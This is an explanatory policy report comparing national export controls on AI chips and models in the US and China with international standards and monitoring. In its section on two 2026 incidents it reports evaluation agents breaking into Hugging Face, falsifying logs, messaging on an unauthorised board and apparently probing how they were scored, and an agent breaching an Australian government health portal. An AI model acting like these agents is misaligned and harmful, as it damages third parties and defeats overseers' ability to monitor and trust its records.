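# International standards and monitoring for dangerous AI compared with national control of access

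## Dangerous AI and the two ways governments can respond

Governments can try to limit the harm from very powerful artificial intelligence in two broad ways. The first is national gatekeeping, in which one government decides alone who may build, use, export or import such systems. The second is shared standards with monitoring, in which several governments agree on common definitions, tests and duties and then check one another. Which works better depends a good deal on the technology, especially on how soon an ability that one country holds back appears elsewhere.

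### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The leading models change every few months. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, had the top score among publicly available closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026).

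Developers train such a model by using computers to adjust billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model handles text and code well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use a marker near 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). Compute is only a proxy for ability, and better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, so the marker becomes outdated unless governments revise it.

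Control depends even more on whether the developer publishes the weights after training. The developer of a closed model keeps them, and users reach the model only through a service that the developer can monitor, change or switch off. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Organisations can then run the model without sending their data to anyone, no supplier can withdraw it, and safety researchers can study its internal workings.

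The drawback is that a release cannot be undone. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and recall the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has an effect after release, but whoever holds the weights can often undo it. AISI's testers did not need to do so when DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of their hacking tasks, because they could ask again a few times. Open models are also cheap to misuse. At list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

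### Which capabilities governments call dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm. GCSP finds that four concerns recur across very different political systems: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and systems that act beyond their operators' control. Measurement is most advanced for cyberattack.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test AI models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and then works alone. In a joint assessment with AISI, last updated in August, CAISI (2026) reported that the strongest closed models complete the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3, an open-weight model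 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in one attempt out of ten. Nobody defends the simulated network, and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the result is evidence about small and badly protected systems rather than a well-run bank.

In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases. On 2 December the US National Security Agency told agencies to strengthen their encryption, citing discoveries by frontier AI companies as well as progress in quantum computing. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies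 added that the AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

The best public figures for biology are a year old. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, troubleshooting experiments and answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, where they beat the expert baseline by up to 60%. A would-be attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, but good answers remove one obstacle. Developers differ in how carefully they restrict such answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models did.

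Loss of control is the hardest of these dangers to measure, and GCSP calls it the most debated. Testers mostly measure a precondition for it, the ability to work for long stretches without help. According to AISI, by late 2025 models could succeed in more than 40% of attempts at software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5% two years earlier. A model that can do this will not necessarily exceed its instructions, but some did in 2026.

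### Two incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation with a large group of agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks on its own. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) how about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The attack seemed to METR to be mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation was scored.

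The timing counts against relying on the developer to raise the alarm. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face had used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

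In that attack, an American company's agents targeted another American company, Hugging Face. The second incident crossed a border. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia was responsible for protecting the portal, but a company in California decided how to build and contain the agent.

Neither case required anyone to ship a chip or a set of weights abroad. Export controls forbid the transfer of a technology to foreign places or persons, or require a licence for it. They would probably have made no difference in these cases, because the agents did their damage over the internet. Users in any country can also download open weights, and the government of the country where the weights were released cannot recall them.

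### How long a lead lasts

A government that keeps a closed model out of foreign hands keeps the model's abilities scarce only until someone else releases a model that is about as good. Researchers estimate how long that takes by looking back from an open-weight model to the first closed model that scored as high. Raschka uses an index of general ability, Epoch AI uses one index for general ability and another for cyber skills, and the two government institutes use their own tests.

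| Who measured | What trails the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model overall | 93 days |
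| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model | 177 days |

Most of these models are Chinese, and most Chinese companies publish their best models, so people often treat the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag as one number. But Amazon's Ergo is American and open, and it trails by about six months.

The figures show no clear trend. Epoch AI put the average general lag at three months in October 2025, so by its measure the gap has grown slightly since. AISI found that the cyber gap had shrunk from the 6–10 months seen for models from early and mid-2025. A single release also changes the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

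Estimates of how far the same model trails the frontier can differ too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), DeepSeek wrote that its V4 was about three to six months behind. CAISI estimated about eight months. When Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models at building the visible part of websites. A week later, CAISI and AISI published tests on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Both findings can be true, but the cyber result is the relevant one for a government that wants to keep a dangerous capability scarce, and a good score on building websites is little evidence of cyber ability.

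Based on the recent record, a restriction that starts when a closed model is released provides about three to seven months before an open-weight model catches up. AISI sees this as time for defenders with access to the closed model to fix the flaws it finds. AISI also warns that the past lag does not show whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

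Policy can also change the interval. China's best models trail by about six and a half months, though researchers would expect a lag of about 13 months from its computing power alone, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which argues against treating Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down. It attributes much of the difference to distillation, in which a company puts millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. Companies can't distil a model they can't access, so restricting access may lengthen the lag somewhat. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months as American companies block distillation and Washington tightens the rules on renting chips abroad.

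The same lag also comes up in the debate over how much the United States can slow its own companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow by no more than their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If nobody can say how large a lead is enough, a longer one will not by itself settle whether to restrain the leading companies.

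### From acting alone to acting together

National gatekeeping covers any measure a government takes on its own authority to decide who gets powerful AI. The government may license developers, forbid a release, control exports or keep out foreign models. It can act immediately, without other countries' consent. But its reach is limited by its borders and by how long other countries take to catch up. Even the American controls on chips depend on another country, since the only company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines is Dutch. The American and Dutch governments have together blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours.

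A shared standard is a definition, test, threshold or duty that two or more governments apply in the same way. A threshold is the measurable point at which a duty or restriction begins, such as an amount of training compute or a test result. Monitoring means collecting information on AI development and incidents, at home or abroad. Verification is monitoring that governments use to establish whether a party to an agreement is complying. It is much harder than other monitoring because a government must let others see things it would rather keep private.

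These two responses are extremes, and much current policy lies between them. Governments can write separate national rules around similar tests without making commitments to each other. GCSP describes several governments moving this way, with similar compute thresholds, testing before release and quick reporting of serious incidents. The American version, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, is voluntary. In the joint test of Kimi K3, for example, two governments ran the model through the same simulated attack and published one result, but each remained free to decide what to do about it. Such an arrangement is easy to start, but a country can also quietly drop a test without breaking any agreement, and the others may not find out.

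International agreements also depend on national rules. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

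## How the United States and China control AI on their own

The United States and China each restrict AI at several points. A government can control who buys the chips, who rents them, who uses a finished model, when a developer may release it, and who receives its weights. The United States started with chips and did not turn to models in earnest until 2026. China first regulated services offered to its own public and now proposes to license exports of model technology. Some of the newest rules were written to close gaps in older ones.

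### American controls on chips and rented computing power

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China to slow its military modernisation. BIS had to revise the rules within a year. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it replaced its test of how fast chips exchange data with one based on performance density, roughly computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, because restricted goods were reaching China through third countries.

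Those rules apply when somebody ships a chip, but they left it unclear whether a Chinese company could rent the same chip in a foreign data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. Since October 2023 BIS had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but the wording did not mention computing sold as a service, so renting looked lawful.

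On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule restricting remote access to advanced computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) expected it to take effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from a listed country more than a set amount of computing power. The list covers Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

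BIS set the amount at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At full speed, a cluster of that size performs about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Epoch AI estimates in the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026). Training one such model on this cluster would take about ten months at full speed, and longer in practice because no training run keeps its chips fully busy. A company could still train smaller models on a cluster of this size.

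The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting one training run between sites that share work. The customer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected providers, though that would help more with running finished models than with training a large one. The rule can also affect chips that a data centre lawfully bought and installed long ago, because the operator needs permission from BIS before taking on a large Chinese customer. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the operator cannot or will not answer questions about this, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping anything.

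Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires a licence to send the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted, unless the recipients are American companies that meet reporting requirements. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt from the remote-access rule.

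Even well-enforced chip controls act slowly, because they make new models harder to train but don't affect existing ones. Chinese developers can also use Chinese chips or distil stronger models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, credits the chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead so far, but notes that their Chinese rivals are finding workarounds.

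### From chips to models

BIS has also tried to control model weights directly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, whatever the destination, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). BIS would normally have approved exports to 18 friendly countries and territories and refused the rest. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

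BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of its requirements applied, and the chip rule of November 2026 formally rescinds it. The United States therefore has no general compute threshold for exports of model weights. In the meantime, the Commerce Department found a more direct way to control a model.

### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

Anthropic offered two versions of its most advanced model in June 2026. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had at first limited Mythos to a group of partners who would use it to secure important software. Fable 5 was the same model with extra guardrails for the general public. The guardrails made a public release defensible, so a way around them would matter a great deal.

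Amazon reported that it had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's restrictions. Gold reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon was the "trusted partner" the government cited when it said that a jailbreak could give Fable users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disputed how significant this was, calling the jailbreaks "simple" and saying that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses.

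On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that placed both models under export control. The company had to stop all use by foreign nationals, including its own employees. American export law has long counted the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing is sent abroad. A ban of this kind therefore depends on citizenship rather than location. A German engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office would have been covered, just as a customer in Berlin was.

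Anthropic responded to the ban on foreigners by switching off both models for all its customers, including Americans, probably because checking every user's nationality would have taken far longer than the order allowed. An online service usually knows a customer's email address and payment card, but neither proves citizenship.

The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to government-approved organisations. The unguarded model thus came back before the guarded one, which makes sense if the government was worried about who would use it, because officials could choose the users of Mythos but not those of a public product. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

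*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic committed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company for two weeks to analyse and approve Fable 5. Neither side disclosed what risks they had addressed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model was safer on 1 July than on 11 June.

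The order worked because both models were closed, so Anthropic could switch them off and, 18 days later, begin switching them back on. A similar letter to the developer of an open-weight model would not have stopped people from using copies they had already downloaded.

### Review before release

The White House took a different approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of partners with government approval, because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI complied but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to Gold.

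President Trump's executive order of June 2026 makes review before release more regular. It provides for developers to give the government early access to new models for testing. Officials can then examine a model while its developer can still change it, which is much better than learning about a jailbreak after the public has had the model for some time. But participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no control over foreign companies that publish their weights.

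The system may be less voluntary than it seems, because a company that had watched Anthropic lose its two best products overnight would think hard before refusing a request from the same government. That pressure may make the system more effective. It also means that officials and companies set the real limits on a release in private, so other developers and the public cannot see what standard officials applied.

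A testing rule that applies only when a model is released to customers also does not cover models that developers are still testing or using internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### What China already requires

China's oldest controls on AI models cover services offered to its own public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to people in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. These requirements give Beijing considerable influence over what Chinese users can access, but they do little to control models that a company builds for internal use or offers only to customers abroad, because the measures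 exempt companies that do not serve the Chinese public.

China regulates technology exports under a different body of law. Since 2001 the Commerce Ministry has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American assets. The owner then needed Beijing's permission to hand over the recommendation technology.

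An exporter of restricted technology applies to the provincial commerce department before signing a contract. Science officials review the technology, the department issues a letter of intent, and the company applies for the licence itself after signing. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a guide for Chinese companies going abroad, found that officials decide case by case and that the public cannot look up the results. Few companies had applied, and many were unsure whether the catalogue's broad wording covered them.

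China's Foreign Trade Law also lets the Commerce Ministry, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology that is not in the catalogue, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*. This power resembles the powers Washington used in June.

### The Commerce Ministry's draft of October 2026

By July 2026 Chinese officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, Reuters reported. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of which concern AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda &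 Neal.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, lists the main proposed bans and licence requirements. The bans would cover AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also cover high-performance agents that work in such systems, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence, as would advanced agent technology, some chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

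The entry with the widest effect on frontier models covers their "core technology", which includes the weights, source code, important checkpoints saved during training, and methods for making training or use more efficient. An exporter would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests.

The first test is training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold also appeared in a 2023 Biden executive order, the AI Diffusion Rule and a California law, so it is close to an international convention. According to estimates in ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much compute. The compute test alone would therefore not apply the draft to any model then available.

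The draft's size threshold, two trillion parameters, is a stricter test. Four Chinese models had crossed it: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which a very large model activates only a small part of itself for each piece of work. This saves computing power, so a model can be huge and capable with modest training compute. A parameter threshold covers these models, but developers choose the number of parameters and could stay just below it.

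The third test is a place in the global top ten on public evaluations, which cover general performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. A ranking keeps up with progress, unlike a fixed number. However, the draft names no ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree. A modest model could qualify because many people use it, and a company could come under control because a competitor's score fell.

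Reports differ on how these tests relate to another condition, the use of "important data". Chinese regulators use this term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the draft as restricting models that were trained on important data and also meet the size or ranking test. On that reading, a model with three trillion parameters would not be restricted if it was trained without important data.

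The lawyers' reading is more convincing. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats important data and core technology as separate grounds for control. The draft has exceptions for important data, for instance when they make up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the company meets several safety conditions, or when they are lawfully public, but the firm points out that these exceptions do not free a model from the core-technology tests. Akin also lists the two grounds separately, and ChinaTalk reads the three tests as alternatives. A large model would therefore need a licence even if its training data were harmless.

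The proposed treatment of a model also depends on how a company delivers it. The table shows the proposed treatment of a restricted model that has not used core data.

| Form of delivery | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Online use through an app, a website or another company's software | No export licence |
| A lightweight version that runs on a user's device | No export licence |
| Full weights for a customer abroad | Licence |
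| The company's own cloud service abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| New open-source release | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | Outside the controls |

In answers to journalists published in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry said that the controls depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. When a foreign customer sends questions to a model in Beijing, the customer receives answers and the technology stays in China, but a customer who receives the weights can run the model without the Chinese company, even if the company keeps the intellectual property. The ministry has not defined "lightweight", so the exemption for small versions could be narrow or broad.

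The American order of June stopped people from using two models whose weights had not moved, while the Chinese draft would require a licence to move weights but let foreigners keep using restricted models online. The Chinese approach is well suited to preventing foreign companies from copying Chinese technology. It is less suited to preventing cyberattacks, because an attacker abroad may need only the model's answers. The Chinese provider could cut that attacker off, but the draft would not require a licence for the online service.

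Most new open-source releases would probably also go ahead. The ministry promised automatic licences that companies could in practice get as soon as they filed, and said most AI technology would remain free to export. But a developer with a very large unreleased model has a reason to publish it before the rules take effect, because they don't cover technology that is already public.

The draft has two aims. The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and dangerous tools away from criminals and other non-state groups, and the ban on malicious-code technology fits that aim. Other entries serve the second aim, which is to protect Chinese industry. China has often used the catalogue for technologies in which it dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing. Within six weeks of the draft, Beijing also announced controls on advanced humanoid robots. Jacob Feldgoise, an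 analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that China is "systematically identifying and controlling" technologies in which its firms play a key role, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026).

The new bans and licences were still proposals at the end of November. Comments closed on 15 November, and Akin wrote on 20 November that the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were both still unsettled. No adoption had been reported by 1 December.

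### Registration in the meantime

The Chinese announcement's registration requirement took effect on the day it was published. Until the new catalogue is in force, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. It applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

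The rule on foreign control covers deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. The companies signed the deal in December 2025, and a Chinese security review later led to its reversal. ChinaTalk expects similar sales to need an export licence in future, so moving a company's headquarters would no longer put it outside Beijing's authority.

Registration does not itself require the ministry's approval, but it lets officials monitor exports. Exporters report the recipient, the intended use and the secrecy grade of the technology, so officials learn what is leaving the country before they settle the final list. Earlier revisions of the catalogue had no such system. The form also covers exports without a contract, which may be a way for officials to learn about open-source releases. The system is weak because each company decides for itself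 whether its technology is on the list, and companies that want to hide their exports have little reason to answer correctly.

### How well gatekeeping works

Supporters of national control of access argue that a government can act quickly, does not have to trust its rivals, and can keep a lead in dangerous abilities long enough to use it.

The events of June partly support the claim about speed. One letter took two frontier models offline almost overnight, which no international body could have done. China's registration duty started on the day officials announced it. But governments act quickly mainly when they stop something or demand information. Writing a workable rule takes much longer. Chinese companies were renting American chips abroad for years before BIS released its rule on remote access. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

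Haste also brings legal risk, which is greatest for the new chip rule. BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. A company that challenges the rule could ask why BIS wanted the bill if it already had that authority. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule barred these services all along. Companies that relied on the agency's silence could therefore be treated as past violators.

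The order against Anthropic also raises the question of whether letting someone ask a model questions is an export. If renting out a chip was not an export under the old advice, a company could argue that this is not one either. Anthropic settled with the Commerce Department in less than three weeks, and the agreement left the question open for the next developer that receives such a letter.

Gatekeeping also does not require the United States and China to trust each other's promises. Keeping a chip out of China has an effect whatever Chinese officials intend. This is the strongest argument for acting alone, especially while neither country can inspect the other's data centres. But the American rule works only if operators in Malaysia or Brazil investigate their customers and exporters act on what they learn. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions against countries that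 tolerate evasion, which suggests that it does not expect all of them to cooperate willingly. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which is the kind of help the United States needs.

A government acting alone also learns little about the other country's AI. Chip controls can make a large Chinese training run less likely, but American officials cannot learn from them what the models already in Chinese laboratories can do or whether an accident has happened. Chinese officials have the same problem with American companies. To find out, either government needs intelligence, public test results or the other side's cooperation.

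The third claim, that gatekeeping preserves a lead, is more persuasive for chips than for access to models. China's largest training runs remain far below 10²⁶ FLOP, which ChinaTalk attributes to a shortage of computing power compared with the United States. Chip controls are probably part of the reason. Restricting a finished model preserves less of a lead, since open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in about three to seven months. If Anthropic was right that other public models had similar weaknesses, the order against Fable 5 preserved an even shorter lead.

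The order took Mythos away from defenders, who use it to find and repair flaws, as well as from attackers. From 12 to 26 June, it used up part of America's lead without letting most of those defenders benefit from it. The partial return of Mythos used the time better, because approved organisations could work with the model while it remained hard for others to obtain.

A lead in AI does not make a country's own companies careful. Controlling AI at home requires rules for testing and containment, which a government can adopt whether its rival is ahead or behind.

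Another objection concerns fairness as well as safety. In June the US government acted on a report from Amazon, decided which organisations could regain access to Mythos, and lifted the ban in return for commitments it negotiated with a single company. OpenAI received a request instead of an order. There may have been good reasons for the difference, but without a published standard, companies cannot know in advance what will lead to a ban or how to end one. China's system has the same fault, because its draft combines precise numbers with an open-ended top-ten test and the officials who grant licences do not publish their decisions. Mondaq's guide suggests that a company's fame and influence on public opinion may affect the outcome, along with its technology.

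Governments could correct much of this without an international agreement. They could publish the tests they use, give reasons for each decision and let companies appeal. Published tests would also help foreign governments judge whether a ban was meant to address a real danger or to protect domestic firms.

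## Whether restriction by one country leads the other to release its models openly

One objection to the June order against Anthropic was that it would help Chinese companies. Dawn reported that the American restrictions had increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. A stronger version of the argument holds that when one country locks its AI down, its rival publishes models that it would otherwise have kept closed. A lockdown would then put dangerous capabilities into more hands instead of fewer. The argument has four premises:

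- Restriction leaves customers without a model they want.
- A country that is behind gains users and trust by releasing weights.
- Its government allows the release.
- The released models are capable enough to defeat the restriction.

Each premise was at least partly true in 2026. But the conclusion also requires that the restriction changed what Chinese companies did, and the dates make that doubtful.

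### The order of events

The events that seem to support the argument happened close together. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its order on 12 June. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) later judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. On 16 July Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China (2026). On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that this was a rare chance to encourage open source. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days later.

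Customers were also moving away from the large American companies. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, according to Dawn.

Most of that fall must have happened before the order, which came less than three weeks before the end of June. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in the four days after the order. Moonshot had about five weeks, which is probably too short to plan, train and test a model as large as Kimi K3, and the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by the time Kimi K3 launched. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) also points out that Chinese companies had been publishing strong models since at least January 2025, when DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model.

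The order could still have influenced the decision to publish a model that was already finished. A company that switched from closed to open releases after June, or brought a release forward, would be good evidence of this. Moonshot did not switch, because it had already published Kimi K2.5. Z.ai became slightly more cautious. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it held the weights back for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

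### What customers lost

The June order covered only two models. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its American competitors, so probably few were left without a model that could do their work. They had more reason to worry about relying on a supplier whose best product could disappear overnight. Oren Michels, who runs the software company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that a product that depends entirely on one frontier model is much less reliable. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June that if Washington could suddenly "turn off the switch", it would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

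A customer with this worry might add a Chinese model as a backup and keep it after Fable 5 returned. Chinese models did remain popular. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of American usage on OpenRouter in August. According to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the three most-used models on the service in October were all Chinese.

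These figures measure different things from the 55% and 33%, so they do not show a jump after June. The closest thing to a continuous series comes from *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. It reports that Chinese open models accounted for more than 30% of American companies' weekly usage on OpenRouter from February to July, peaking at 46%. Their share had therefore reached 30% about four months before the order.

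OpenRouter is also an imperfect sample of the market. Its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a bank with a long contract. But its records leave out companies that download a model and run it themselves, which would make open models look less popular than they are.

Customers can also worry about relying on Chinese models. Cursor, an American coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. It has since told Congress that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

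### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Price explains much of the growth in usage. An OpenRouter analyst told Science and Technology Daily that Chinese models are 60% to 80% cheaper than leading American ones. Uren cites a congressional finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Open weights help keep prices low, because any cloud company with enough chips can offer the same model and compete for its users.

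Open models also give customers more control. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility", whereas a company can retrain an open model on its own data. Customers can also keep their data in-house, which matters particularly with Chinese models because many foreign customers would hesitate to send their records to a server in China. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers.

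A developer loses some revenue by publishing weights, but a company that is behind loses less, because few customers will pay a high price for the second-best closed model. Releasing that model for free can also make its developer famous. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes Chinese companies as having traded revenue for global adoption and brand recognition. Webster adds that the attention helps start-ups find investors and staff, and that users of Alibaba's open Qwen models may later buy its cloud services.

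The shortage of chips gives Chinese developers another reason to publish their models' weights. Webster notes that a company with few chips struggles to serve many customers while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, customers and foreign cloud companies can run the model on their own chips. The American chip controls that began in 2022, rather than the order of June 2026, may therefore have encouraged open release.

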